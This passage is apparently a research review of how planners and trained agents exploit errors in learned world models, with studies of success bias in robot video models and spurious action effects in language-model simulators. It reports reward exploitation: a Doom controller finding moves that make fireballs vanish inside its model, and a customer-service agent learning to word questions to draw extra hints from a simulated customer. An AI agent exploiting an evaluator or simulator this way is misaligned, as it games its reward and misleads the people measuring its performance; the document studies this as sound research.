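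More search does not always hurt, and *Search or Scoring?* (2026) offers a test for when it will. The test uses the planner's own model to score a sequence of actions known to solve the task. If this known solution scores better than anything the planner found, the planner missed it, and a larger search could help. If the planner's failed plans score at least as well, the model's scores are wrong, and a larger search will tend to find more failing plans that score well. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot tasks, the known solution never scored better than the planner's candidates. In other settings, the planner had not found the right actions. The paper's explanation is that models predict well near their training data and worse away from it, so search becomes harmful once the errors grow large enough.

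*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that the errors the optimiser concentrates on are rare in the training data, so they barely affect an accuracy score. Keeping the search close to familiar actions reduces the exploitation of these errors but does not eliminate it, according to *Back on Track* (2026), which used this method on a robot.

The choice of planner may matter less than one might expect. Some planners sample many plans and keep the best, while others follow the model's gradient, which can lead them directly towards the model's errors. *Successive Convexification* combined the two methods and found no evidence that this exploited the model more than sampling alone did.

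All these experiments measured progress towards a goal, not empowerment. An empowerment calculation would probably exploit errors in the same models, because it also searches their predictions for a maximum. It would favour somewhat different errors, since it rewards actions for having distinct results, whether or not those results are good.

### Letting the planner choose the error

In one well-known algorithm, planners exploit a model's uncertainty by design. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, call it H-UCRL, short for Hallucinated Upper-Confidence Reinforcement Learning. Its planner chooses the agent's action and also chooses where, within the model's range of uncertainty, the next state will fall:

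next state = μ(s, a) + β Σ(s, a) η, with every component of η between −1 and 1

Here μ is the model's best prediction, Σ is its uncertainty about each component of the state, and β sets the width of the allowed range. If η is 0, the outcome matches the best prediction. If it is 1 or −1, the outcome falls at the edge of the range. Curi and colleagues call the components of η "hallucinated" controls. There is one for each component of the state, and the planner is not penalized for using them, even in tasks that penalize real actions.

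Suppose a robot on a straight track has jammed wheels, so no command moves it. Its model was trained without data on this situation and predicts that the robot will stay put, give or take half a metre. In its plans, H-UCRL's planner can then place the robot anywhere within that metre. If positions 10 cm apart count as different, the planner can reach 11 of them, which is 3.46 bits of control, although the real robot has 0. If the uncertainty stays the same at each step, the planner can reach any of 101 positions in ten steps, which is 6.66 bits.

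This is useful for exploration because only the real action goes to the robot. If the planner predicts that a command will move the robot half a metre and the robot stays where it is, the model learns from the result and its uncertainty shrinks, which limits how wrong the planner can be next time. Curi and colleagues prove that, for some kinds of model, this process eventually brings performance arbitrarily close to the best possible, provided that the model's uncertainty estimate is wide enough to contain the truth. The guarantee weakens quickly as tasks get longer, because it contains a factor raised to the power of the number of steps.

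One test of H-UCRL used a pendulum that the agent must swing upright, with a reward only near the top and a penalty for every action. Because reaching the top is uncertain, the expected reward may not outweigh the penalties for an ordinary planner, which then leaves the pendulum hanging. All the methods solved the task when there was no penalty, but only H-UCRL solved it at the largest penalty. It had no advantage on two robot-arm tasks with more frequent rewards.

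The same plan would be a badly misleading measurement of control. It describes what the agent could achieve if every uncertain outcome turned out as planned, which is untested until the agent acts. Such plans can go wrong even in exploration. Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok (2024), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Thompson Sampling*, tested a version of H-UCRL on a simulated robot that had to visit as many valuable cells as possible. It did not reach the best performance within 200,000 steps, and they suggest "infeasible optimism" as a possible reason, meaning that the planner aimed for rewarding states that the robot could not reach.

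Searching over many actions gives an ordinary planner something similar to the hallucinated controls in H-UCRL. Each action has its own prediction error, so when the planner chooses an action, it also chooses an error. H-UCRL keeps the errors within a stated range, but an ordinary planner has no such limit. A cautious design would do the reverse of H-UCRL and penalise uncertain predictions.

### The game without fireballs

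*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an early and much-cited example. Its task comes from the video game Doom, where monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions, trained a world model on the recordings, and then trained a small controller entirely inside the model.

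In some games in early experiments, the controller moved in ways that kept the monsters from shooting at all. In others, it moved in ways that made fireballs disappear as they began to form. The real game has no such moves, so this is a spurious action effect.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the controller could find these moves. The model was an approximation and was least reliable in situations unlike those in the recordings. The controller could also read the model's internal state, like a player who can read the game engine's memory.

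They then varied the model's sampling temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into each predicted frame. For each temperature they trained a controller in the model and tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

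The controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures got near-perfect scores in the model, but in the real game they did no better than a player acting at random, who averaged 210. The controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 did better in the real game than in the model, because the extra randomness made the model harder than the real game.

At the lowest temperature, the monsters never shot, whatever the controller did. This error is success bias, and it hid the real control that a player has by dodging. The gap at that setting, 2,086 against 193, therefore doesn't measure the size of the false control. The vanishing fireballs were false control, but the table has no separate figure for them.

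Raising the temperature made Ha and Schmidhuber's model harder to exploit, probably because randomness weakens the link between an action and its result. But too much randomness left the controller unable to learn, so they had to find a suitable temperature by trial and error.

### Subtracting the duplicates

When the search is for control itself, there is a further problem. The easiest way to find many different actions is to ignore where they lead. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024), in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, built a method that begins with this inflated count and then corrects it. Its aim is to find a large set of skills, where a skill is a short sequence of actions and two skills count as different only if they end in different states. In slightly simplified notation, the method maximises

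score = I(Z; C) − average of D(p(c | a) ‖ q(c | s′))

Z is the skill, a is its sequence of actions, and s′ is the state in which it ends. The rest works as follows:

1. A learned model p gives each sequence of actions a code, c. The first term is the information that the code carries about the skill. It is high whenever the skills use different actions, even if they all end in the same state.
2. An encoder q sees only the final state and tries to produce the same code.
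3. If two sequences with different codes end in the same state, the encoder cannot tell which code to produce, so it has to spread its probability over both. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the resulting mismatch, and the method subtracts it.

When the agent is walled into a single square, its four moves get four different codes, so the first term is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. All four moves end in the same square, so the best the encoder can do is give each code a probability of 1/4. That makes the divergence 2 bits and the score 0, which is correct. On the open grid, each move ends in a different square, so the encoder matches every code and the score stays at 2 bits.

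If the correction is too weak, duplicates count as real control. With the correction at half its proper weight, the walled-in agent would score 1 bit. Without the correction, it would score 2 bits, the same as the agent on the open grid. Levy and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their own method. When a skillset is too large for the number of available states, training may trade some mismatch for an "artificially high" first term. They therefore train a new model solely to match the encoder before deciding how many skills to include.

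The correction also depends on sequences of actions that the agent has carried out, so an untried sequence can raise the score before there is any evidence against it. The agent then adopts the sequence, observes where it ends, and drops it if another skill already leads there. As in H-UCRL, the overestimate encourages exploration, and acting in the real environment corrects it.

That safeguard would probably fail if the final states came from a faulty simulator. If a language model wrote a different final state for every sequence of actions, the encoder could match every code. The divergence would be zero and no duplicates would be removed, even after the agent had tried every action. Nobody appears to have tested this case.

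Levy and colleagues compared their method with three versions of an earlier one, Skillset Empowerment. One version had access to the true simulator, one learned its own simulator, and one learned a simplified model that predicts codes instead of full observations. The table gives the average size of the skillsets over five runs in two of the test environments, converted to bits:

| Method | Four rooms, with an object to carry | Mountain car |
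|---|---|---|
| Latent-Predictive Empowerment | 12.4 | 8.8 |
| Skillset Empowerment, true simulator | 12.6 | 8.8 |
| Skillset Empowerment, learned simulator | 2.6 | 8.7 |
| Skillset Empowerment, learned code model | 3.5 | 6.3 |

In the four-rooms environment, every action also sends the agent to a randomly chosen room, which makes the results hard to predict. The learned simulator was good enough for the task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, which has no such randomness.

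The learned models gave much smaller skillsets, but this need not contradict the idea that bad models make control look greater than it is. The figures describe the skills that each method ended up with, not how far its estimates were off during training. Levy and colleagues attribute the small skillsets to inaccurate measurements of how different the skills were. An agent that optimises a faulty measure of control may well end up with little real control.

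### Learning to work a simulated user

Agents can exploit language models as well as models of physics. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents for customer-service tasks such as handling orders and bookings. The agent worked with a real database that blocked forbidden changes, however the agent worded its requests. The agent's reward depended on whether the database ended up in the right state. Only the customer was simulated, by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2.

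To see whether agents learned to exploit the simulated customer, Zeng and colleagues trained one agent with the simulator at a temperature of 0.1, which made the customer's replies predictable, and another at 1.0. The low-temperature agent earned higher rewards and learned faster. They then tested both agents on a separate benchmark with a different language model, GPT-4.1, as the customer. On the retail tasks, the low-temperature agent's score peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The high-temperature agent's scores held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in the test, the low-temperature agent's scores stayed high.

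Zeng and colleagues conclude that the first agent had learned to exploit the simulator's habits, for instance by wording its questions to draw out extra hints. More training helped the agent with one simulated customer and hurt it with another, which fits their explanation. But this could also have happened if the agent had only grown used to one style of conversation and become worse at handling others. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to check the conversations for replies that the agent could get from DeepSeek-V3.2 but not from other simulated customers. The test also replaced one language model with another, so it doesn't show how either agent would do with people.

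## Do learned models of robots respond correctly to actions?

The planning experiments above show that a search can find actions for which a model predicts overly good results. In 2026, several groups tested whether learned models of robots also mispredict the effects of actions when no search is involved. They held the starting scene fixed, changed only the action, and compared the prediction with what should happen. In the predictions, the robot's arm mostly moves as commanded, but the objects it handles often behave as if the task had gone well anyway.

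### The arm follows the command, the object may not

The crudest test is to give a model the wrong actions and measure how much worse its predictions get. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) replaced the recorded actions with those from another clip. The error in the predicted pixels rose by 62% to 102% on familiar kinds of scene and by 20% to 26% on unfamiliar ones. These models do use the actions, though perhaps less in unfamiliar scenes. The replacement actions in those scenes came from the same task and may have resembled the right ones, which could also explain the smaller increase.

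Results also vary between tasks. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) ranked candidate futures by how closely they matched a model's prediction and recorded the rank of the true future, so a lower number is better. For ALOHA, a two-armed robot, the average rank was 98 with the correct actions and 636 with shuffled ones. For LIBERO-10, a set of simulated household tasks, it was 50 with the correct actions, 56 with shuffled ones and 81 with none, so shuffled actions gave most of the benefit of correct ones. On a third task, PushT, adding actions made the predictions worse.

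Much of what changes in a robot video is the arm itself, so a model can pass such tests while getting the objects wrong. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the arm's motion and the objects' behavior separately in *DreamTrue*. They altered recorded movements of the AgiBot robot to make 160 test cases, and asked three annotators to look for impossible events in the predicted videos. Before its final stage of training, their model followed the gripper's commanded path more closely than any of four rival models. Yet in 48% of its videos, at least two of the three annotators found an implausible interaction, such as an object rising with the gripper after a missed grasp.

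The final stage of training cut that figure to 6%. Li and colleagues trained a second model on human labels to spot visible defects, then rewarded the world model for avoiding them, including when it was given altered actions for which no real recording existed. But a video without visible defects can still be wrong. For example, it may show a cup staying in a weak grip from which a real cup would slip.

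### Actions that ought to fail

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, tested 12 model configurations on actions designed to fail. Their term for success bias is optimism bias, which they define as:

optimism bias = the probability that the predicted video shows success, given that the action would really fail

They report the complement, 1 minus optimism bias, as "failure preservation".

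Each test begins with a recorded series of actions that succeeds. Yang and colleagues then alter it in one of six ways: the robot grips too weakly, lets go too early, opens its hand before the arm arrives, shakes while touching the object, tilts its wrists, or overshoots the object. To weaken the grip, for instance, they halve the hand commands from 40% of the way through the series onward. Half of the configurations receive the altered motor commands as numbers, and the other half receive a written description of the failure.

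Failure preservation ranged from 12.8% to 87.2%, and nine of the 12 configurations scored below 50%. The table gives six of them, with the number of parameters in billions (B) where it distinguishes two versions:

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2B | 14% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo, 2B, trained further on the test robot | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, 14B | 18% | 12.8% |
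| DreamDojo, 14B, trained further on the test robot | 92% | 12.8% |
| Happy Horse | 96% | 56.4% |
| Wan 2.1 | 58% | 87.2% |

Being larger or better at ordinary tasks did not make a model preserve more failures. The larger DreamDojo preserved far fewer than the smaller one. Further training on the test robot made both versions much better at ordinary tasks, but it halved the number of failures the smaller one preserved and did not change the number for the larger one.

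These scores come from a large vision-language model used as an automatic judge. To check their judges, Yang and colleagues collected 16,704 human judgements of physics, action-following and optimism bias on 906 videos. On optimism bias, the judge matched the human judgements 88% of the time overall. For Happy Horse, however, it detected only a third of the cases that people had labelled as biased, so that model's score of 56.4% may be too high.

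The judge's test also differs from the definition. It compares the videos for the original and altered actions at seven frames near the end, and records optimism bias if the object is in roughly the same place or state in most of them. A model that shows the robot failing both times would therefore count as optimistic. This probably happened often. The 14B DreamDojo completed only 18% of ordinary tasks before its further training, but the judge found bias in 87.2% of its tests. Unless those tests used much easier tasks, most of the unchanged outcomes cannot have been successes. The score is better read as a measure of how little the outcome changes when the action does, which is closer to what is needed to estimate control.

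Motor commands are also a harder test than words. One model, the 14B version of Cosmos-GR1, was tested with both and preserved 15.4% of failures when given motor commands and 30.8% when given words. A prompt saying that the robot "releases its grip prematurely" already describes much of the outcome, which a model given motor commands has to predict from numbers alone.

Finally, Yang and colleagues assumed that every altered action would fail and did not run any of them. If some would have succeeded, a model that predicted success for those actions was right.

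### Running the altered actions

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, did run them. They applied the same six kinds of change, at several strengths, to successful demonstrations from LIBERO-Goal, another set of simulated tasks. They left the actions before the change unchanged and recorded whether the robot still completed the task.

Of 1,680 altered sequences, only 484 failed, and even with the strongest alterations fewer than half did. MiraBench uses a different robot and different alteration strengths, so its failure rate may differ, but it seems unsafe to assume that altered sequences always fail.

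The 484 verified failures allow a cleaner test. The model, Cosmos Policy, predicts future images and a value that is higher when the situation looks more promising. Xu and colleagues count a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. As a baseline, they trained the model further on its standard data. For their method, CureWM, they trained another copy for equally long on the same data plus 822 altered sequences from other demonstrations (242 failures and 580 successes).

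| | LIBERO-Goal, baseline | LIBERO-Goal, CureWM | LIBERO-10, baseline | LIBERO-10, CureWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures valued as successes | 79.6% | 30.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Average value gap, success minus failure | 0.003 | 0.282 | −0.001 | 0.003 |
| AUROC | 0.495 | 0.743 | 0.483 | 0.493 |
| Successes valued as failures | 31.0% | 38.0% | 99.1% | 99.4% |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On LIBERO-Goal, the baseline valued about 80% of failures as successes, and its values were no better than guessing at separating the two. CureWM improved this separation a lot but also caused more false alarms. Three repeats of the training gave somewhat weaker results, with 38% to 43% of failures still valued as successes.

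The improvement was uneven. For weak grips, AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86, but for shaking it stayed at about 0.5. For tilted wrists it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but the false-alarm rate nearly doubled, from 35% to 68%. Most of the tilted grasps had worked, so the model may have learned to treat a tilted wrist itself as a sign of failure.

The 80% figure may also not be typical. Most of the demonstrations behind the test failures were in the model's standard training data. Of the 53 failures whose demonstrations were not in that data, the baseline valued only 28% as successes. Those 53 come from three demonstrations, so the difference may be due to the tasks rather than to the model's familiarity with the demonstrations.

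The same problem appeared on a physical robot arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down. Xu and colleagues used Ctrl-World, a model that predicts video, and checked whether its predicted images were closer to a recorded success or a recorded failure. With extra training on successes alone, the predictions for 27 of 30 failing sequences looked more like successes, compared with 10 of 30 with CureWM. This measure probably exaggerates the problem. Three volunteers watched 15 predictions from a version without the repair and judged 8 to show success, while the image measure had counted 13. For CureWM, they judged none to show success, while the image measure had counted 6.

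### Why less optimism is not enough

On LIBERO-10, the baseline gave nearly everything a low value. It therefore valued only 2.5% of failures as successes, far fewer than CureWM did on LIBERO-Goal, but it also valued 99.1% of successes as failures. Its AUROC shows that its values did not predict which actions would work, so the first row of the table is misleading on its own.

The threshold may be part of the reason. The model's target value shrinks by 1% for every step left before success, so even a certain success 70 steps away has a target below 0.5. LIBERO-10 has longer tasks, so even a perfect model would classify many successes there as failures. That would explain the low values but not the AUROC, because a perfect model would still give successes higher values than failures.

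Xu and colleagues produced the same illusion deliberately. They labelled all the altered sequences as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded, and trained a version of the model on those labels. Of the failures used in training, this version valued only 10% as successes, compared with 17% for CureWM, so it was better by the measure of optimism. But it had become pessimistic about altered actions in general, and it gave successful actions an average value of only 0.147.

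A model that can tell successes from failures does not always improve the robot's behaviour either. Xu and colleagues found no statistically established improvement when the robot used a repaired model's values to choose among candidate plans. In a different set of simulated kitchen tasks, one version separated original from altered actions more sharply after training on altered grasps, but the robot then opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28.

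### What success-heavy data fails to teach

Robot datasets consist mostly of demonstrations that worked, because people record tasks to show how they should be done and often discard the failures. Xu and colleagues prove a simple result about what such data can teach. Suppose that in every recorded situation x, the robot took one particular action, π(x). Then for any model f(x, a) that uses the action, there is a model that ignores it,

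h(x) = f(x, π(x)),

and fits the recorded outcomes exactly as well. If every recording shows a gripper closing around a cup and the cup rising, "the cup rises" fits the data as well as "the cup rises if the gripper closes around it".

Pairs of recordings let training distinguish a model that uses the action from one that ignores it. If the same situation appears once with an action that succeeds and once with an action that fails, a model that ignores the action can do no better than give each outcome a probability of 1/2. Its loss under the usual training objective is then at least 1 bit per prediction, and a model that uses the action can avoid almost all of that loss. The theorem shows only that, without such pairs, nothing in the data prevents a model from ignoring actions. A real network may still use them, since it may generalise from related situations.

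Adding failures may therefore not help much unless they show what a different action would have done. The standard LIBERO training data already contained 300 failed attempts among its 2,000 records. Repeating those failures more often during training left 78% of the test failures valued as successes. Xu and colleagues then compared two sources of new failures, using 140 from each and the same amount of training. The value gap was 0.014 with failures from the robot's own attempts and 0.124 with failures from altered demonstrations.

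This comparison favours the altered demonstrations somewhat, because the test failures were of the same six kinds as the altered ones. The two sources also differed in when and how the robot failed, so the shared starting point may not be the whole explanation. Still, the robot's own failures lowered the values of failing and successful actions by similar amounts, which reduced optimism but barely improved the ability to tell the two apart.

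### How much a policy's success rate is inflated

Developers use world models to estimate how often a policy, the program that chooses a robot's actions, will succeed. Li and colleagues measured how far invented completions distort these estimates. They ran four policies on three tasks for two-armed robots in a conventional physics simulator. Of the 240 attempts, 96 succeeded and 144 failed. They fed the same actions to two world models and had people judge the predicted videos.

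Ctrl-World showed 26 of the 144 failures as successes and 13 of the 96 successes as failures, so it put the success rate at 45.4% when the true rate was 40.0%. DreamTrue showed 12 failures as successes and 11 successes as failures. These errors nearly cancelled out, giving an estimate of 40.4%, but its estimate for a single policy on a single task was off by 7 percentage points on average. The comparison left out DreamTrue's earlier version, so it doesn't show how much the final stage of training contributed.

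In that test the actions were fixed in advance. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProWorld*, let the policy respond to each predicted image, so that one invented success can affect everything the robot does next. They compared predicted with real success rates for three policies on four tasks, and fitted a line to the 12 points. In percentage terms, the lines were:

without simulated failures in training: predicted = 0.76 × real + 18.4

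with simulated failures in training: predicted = 0.82 × real + 10.5

A policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed 18% of the time on the first line and 11% on the second. A policy that really succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 87% and 84% of the time, respectively. Success is therefore inflated mainly for weak policies, which makes good and bad policies look more alike than they are. Twelve points are too few to determine these lines precisely, but DreamTrue likewise found that Ctrl-World overstated success most where the true rate was low.

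Wang and colleagues produced the failures by replaying successful attempts in a physics simulator with the arm shifted to one side and keeping the replays in which the object barely rose. Simulated failures made up a tenth of the data in the final adaptation to the real robot. To predict how objects move on contact, *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) also combines successful and failed attempts.

The correlation between predicted and real success rates rose only from 0.93 to 0.95 with the failure data. Correlation ignores a constant offset, so a world model can rank policies well and still make the worst of them look much better than they are. This error may not matter when choosing between two policies, but it does matter when deciding whether a robot can do something at all.

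### What this does to estimates of control

None of these experiments calculated empowerment, so we can only infer whether the models would make it too high or too low. A model that scores 80% of failing actions as successes would overstate whether the robot can reach its goal, but its estimate of empowerment could well be too low, as in the earlier gripper and cup example.

The LIBERO-Goal figures give a rough idea of the size of the error. Suppose a robot chooses equally often between a sequence that works and one that fails. It really has 1 bit of control over whether it succeeds. At the 0.5 threshold, the baseline predicts success for 69% of working sequences and 80% of failing ones, so its prediction carries only about 0.01 bits of information about the choice. After CureWM, the rates are 62% and 30%, which gives about 0.07 bits. These figures pool many situations, so they could miss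 differences that the model predicts within a single situation.

DreamTrue's early version tracked the gripper well. A model like it would preserve most of the robot's control if an evaluator counts the arm's position as part of the outcome, but could lose much of that control if only the object counts.

An invented success can also open up further choices, as the false "granted" did on the simulated server. Suppose a robot can grasp a cup or miss it, and then move its gripper to one of eight places. In reality, the cup ends up in one of those eight places or stays where it was, which makes nine outcomes, or 3.17 bits. If the model shows the cup moving with the gripper even after a miss, there are eight outcomes, or 3 bits, which is only 0.17 bits less than in reality.

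Now suppose the cup is too heavy for the robot to lift. The cup stays put whatever the robot does, so the robot has 0 bits of control over where it ends up. If the model still shows the cup moving with the gripper, the robot appears to have 3 bits.

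## Do language models invent the effects of actions they simulate?

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) reported the first quantitative test of a language model as a simulator of text games. The test separated action-driven changes, such as a tap turning on when the agent turns it, from environment-driven changes, such as a cup in the sink then filling with water. GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 77.1% of the action-driven changes and at most 49.7% of the environment-driven ones.

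Both figures come from cases where something really changed, so they don't measure how often a simulator invents a change where there should be none. Later studies measured this more directly and found that language models seldom invented an effect when they could see the whole state and the tool's code, but often did when the outcome depended on several players' moves at once.

### Calls that should change nothing

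*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui et al., 2026) tested seven frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments. For each call, the model had unusually good information: the complete stored state, the call and the tool's code. It then had to write the tool's reply and list every change to the stored state. Liu and colleagues ran the same call in Python and counted the predicted state as correct only if it matched the real one exactly.

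Twenty of the calls really failed, and another 80 succeeded without changing anything, as a lookup does. All seven models correctly predicted no change for all 20 failing calls, and none made more than one mistake on the other 80. When a call changes nothing, any change a model predicts is a spurious action effect, which is the same kind of error as the false "granted". A simulator that could read the server's permissions table and the code that checks it would probably have left the agent's account unchanged.

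Twenty calls is a small sample, however, and a model with a 10% error rate would get them all right 12% of the time. The failing calls that the paper quotes involve missing records and parameters rather than missing permissions. Each prediction also started from the true state, so a mistake in one call could not affect the next.

A model can also predict the state correctly but write a false reply. For one failing call, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly listed no state changes but wrote "Workout scheduled successfully". An agent that received this reply would have good reason to act as if its request had worked.

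The models did much worse on calls that changed something. Liu and colleagues built a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes from 0 to 12. The table gives the share of calls for which the weakest and strongest of the seven models predicted the state exactly, along with the average for all seven. The last column gives the average share of exactly correct replies.

| Real changes | State right, weakest model | State right, average | State right, strongest model | Reply right, average |
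|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 99.6% | 100% | 63% |
| 1 | 53% | 68% | 81% | 77% |
| 2 | 22% | 35% | 39% | 76% |
| 3 | 0% | 23% | 30% | 77% |
| 4 | 11% | 16% | 19% | 68% |
| 5 | 1% | 4% | 6% | 66% |
| 6 | 3% | 6% | 9% | 62% |
| 7 | 6% | 19% | 24% | 58% |
| 8 to 12 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 38% |

Exact matching is a strict test. One of the original 400 calls verifies a one-time password and makes five changes, including recording the current time. Qwen3.5 identified all five fields and got four of the values right, but its time was 34 seconds off, so the whole prediction counted as wrong. No model could have inferred the exact time from the code. But among calls with three or more changes, only 23% to 28% of the wrong predictions included fields that depend on when the call runs, so these fields can't explain most of the errors.

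Accuracy depends on the kind of change as well as the number. In the original 400 calls, accuracy recovered similarly at seven changes, which Liu and colleagues traced to repetitive updates. A call that blocked ten consecutive days in a rental calendar made ten changes, but all six models they compared predicted the result correctly because the changes followed a single pattern. Letting the models reason before answering helped only a little: they predicted the state correctly for 19% to 25% of the calls that changed something, compared with 10% to 23% without reasoning.

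For estimates of control, whether the model leaves out effects or invents them matters more than how many errors it makes. Among calls with three or more changes that should have created new records, the model left out new records in 68% to 79% of the cases where it got the state wrong. Leaving out an effect tends to hide control, because commands that differ only in the records they create then appear to have the same result.

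The models also invented refusals. One call submitted three valid wildlife sightings, and four of the models rejected them all. DeepSeek-V3.2 called them duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. The other three rejected valid latitudes, such as 38.75, as invalid. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that somebody had already completed a task, although the state showed that it was in progress. An invented refusal makes a working command appear to do nothing, so it too tends to hide control.

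The paper also reports that when a call asked for an analysis of Toyota's shares, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a full analysis of Sony's. This invented consequence need not increase the agent's apparent control. If the agent could have asked for both analyses anyway, it could already reach the state that contains both.

Liu and colleagues did not calculate control in bits, but their results suggest that a simulator given the full state and the tool's code is more likely to understate an agent's control than to overstate it.

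Other simulators work from examples. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) describes one that looks up similar past actions and uses their results as a guide. In a household task, the simulator predicted that an agent would pick up a soap bottle from a bin, but the real environment returned "Nothing happens". In an electrical task, it predicted that a wire would connect a light bulb to a switch, but the real environment didn't recognise the command. The simulator had found similar actions that worked and wrongly predicted that the new ones would too.

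These are small examples of the false "granted", but they are two selected failures and don't show how often it happens. They could also affect an estimate of control differently. If another wording of the wiring command would have worked, accepting the faulty one adds no new state. But if nothing the agent can do would get the soap bottle out of the bin, accepting the action adds a state that the agent can't reach, along with everything the agent might then do with the bottle.

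### Successes that fail on replay

Predicting one step at a time doesn't show what happens when an agent acts on a simulator's mistakes. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to simulate four text environments and let seven agents act inside them. They then replayed the same actions in the real environments, and also let each agent act there directly.

The environments were ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (school science experiments), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (an online shop). The simulators learned from 40,000 recorded attempts for each of the first three and 70,000 for WebShop. One agent, GPT-4o, made all the attempts, including failed ones. The table gives the results for a simulator based on Qwen2.5-7B, with success rates averaged over the seven agents.

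| | Single steps predicted correctly | Success acting in the real environment | Success inside the simulator | Success on replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% |

In the household and science tasks, agents on average succeeded about as often on replay as inside the simulator. In TextWorld, they succeeded less often on replay, mostly because of two agents. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 100% of tasks inside the simulator, but only 69.4% of those attempts worked on replay. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 100% to 76.3%. The other five agents succeeded at least 96.5% of the time on replay.

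GPT-4o-mini succeeded 97.4% of the time when it acted directly in the real game. The difference probably arises because the real game rejects bad commands, and the agent then tries something else. If the simulator accepts a bad command, the agent has no reason to correct it, and the mistake remains in the sequence that Li and colleagues replayed.

About three in ten of this agent's simulated successes were false, but the simulator overstated the agent's possible control over whether it succeeded only slightly, because the agent could already succeed in nearly every real game. The simulator was wrong about which sequences of actions would succeed. In a game that nobody could win, the same mistake would have made success look possible.

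In WebShop, the simulator understated the agent's success rate. GPT-5 completed 51% of tasks in the real environment but only 33% in the simulator, and 31% on replay. A simulated shop has to make up its search results without access to the real shop's inventory. If it leaves out the product the agent needs, the agent can't make a purchase that would be possible in the real shop.

The simulated shop may also offer products that don't exist. If it replaces real products with the same number of invented ones, the agent's control, measured in bits, is still correct even though the options are wrong, much as in the grid model that swapped left and right. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's success on replay rose from 56% of its success in the real shop to nearly 100%.

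Weaker agents tended to do worst on replay, probably because they took actions that GPT-4o had not taken in the recordings. Li and colleagues therefore trained one SciWorld simulator on 1,000 attempts from each of four agents and compared it with another trained on 4,000 attempts by GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on replay was 81% of its real success rate with the four-agent simulator, compared with 49% with the GPT-4o-only one. They conclude that simulators need recordings of varied behaviour.

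That ratio leaves out the success rates the simulators predicted. For the four agents that contributed no recordings to either simulator, more varied recordings raised average success inside the simulator from 25.9% to 43.5%, while success on replay hardly changed, from 33.3% to 33.7%. The simulator went from understating these agents' success by about 7 points to overstating it by about 10.

### Different orders, same board

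Researchers need pairs of actions with the same real result to measure spurious action effects directly, and the board game Diplomacy provides them. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, writing their orders in secret. All the orders take effect together, and the rules determine the next board exactly, so a program can compute what would have happened if one player had given different orders.

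Sometimes an action has no effect. If a French army attacks a province that an equally strong army is defending, it returns to where it started, and the board is the same as if France had ordered it to stay put.

In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 504 rounds from recorded games and two players from each round. For each player, they wrote four alternatives to the real orders: random legal orders, orders sampled by how often players gave them, the real orders with one unit's order changed, and an order for every unit to stay put. A language model predicted the next board for the real orders and for each alternative. If the real orders and an alternative produced the same board under the rules but the model predicted different boards, the difference was a spurious action effect.

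Ni and colleagues tested two prompted models, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol, and two versions of Qwen3 that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on 20,000 examples from recorded games. The models received only the chosen player's orders in one version of the test and every player's orders in the other. In the table, "invented" is how often a model predicted a difference when the real boards were the same, and "missed" is how often it predicted no difference when they differed.

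| Model | Invented, own orders only | Invented, all orders given | Missed, own orders only | Missed, all orders given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna, prompted | 45.9% | 89.7% | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted | 40.4% | 83.3% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 51.5% | 33.1% | 6.0% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 59.6% | 29.4% | 5.6% | 2.9% |

This is the reverse of the pattern for calls to software tools. The models rarely failed to predict some difference when changing the orders had a real effect, but they often predicted one when the change had no effect.

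### How other players' moves pass for one's own effect

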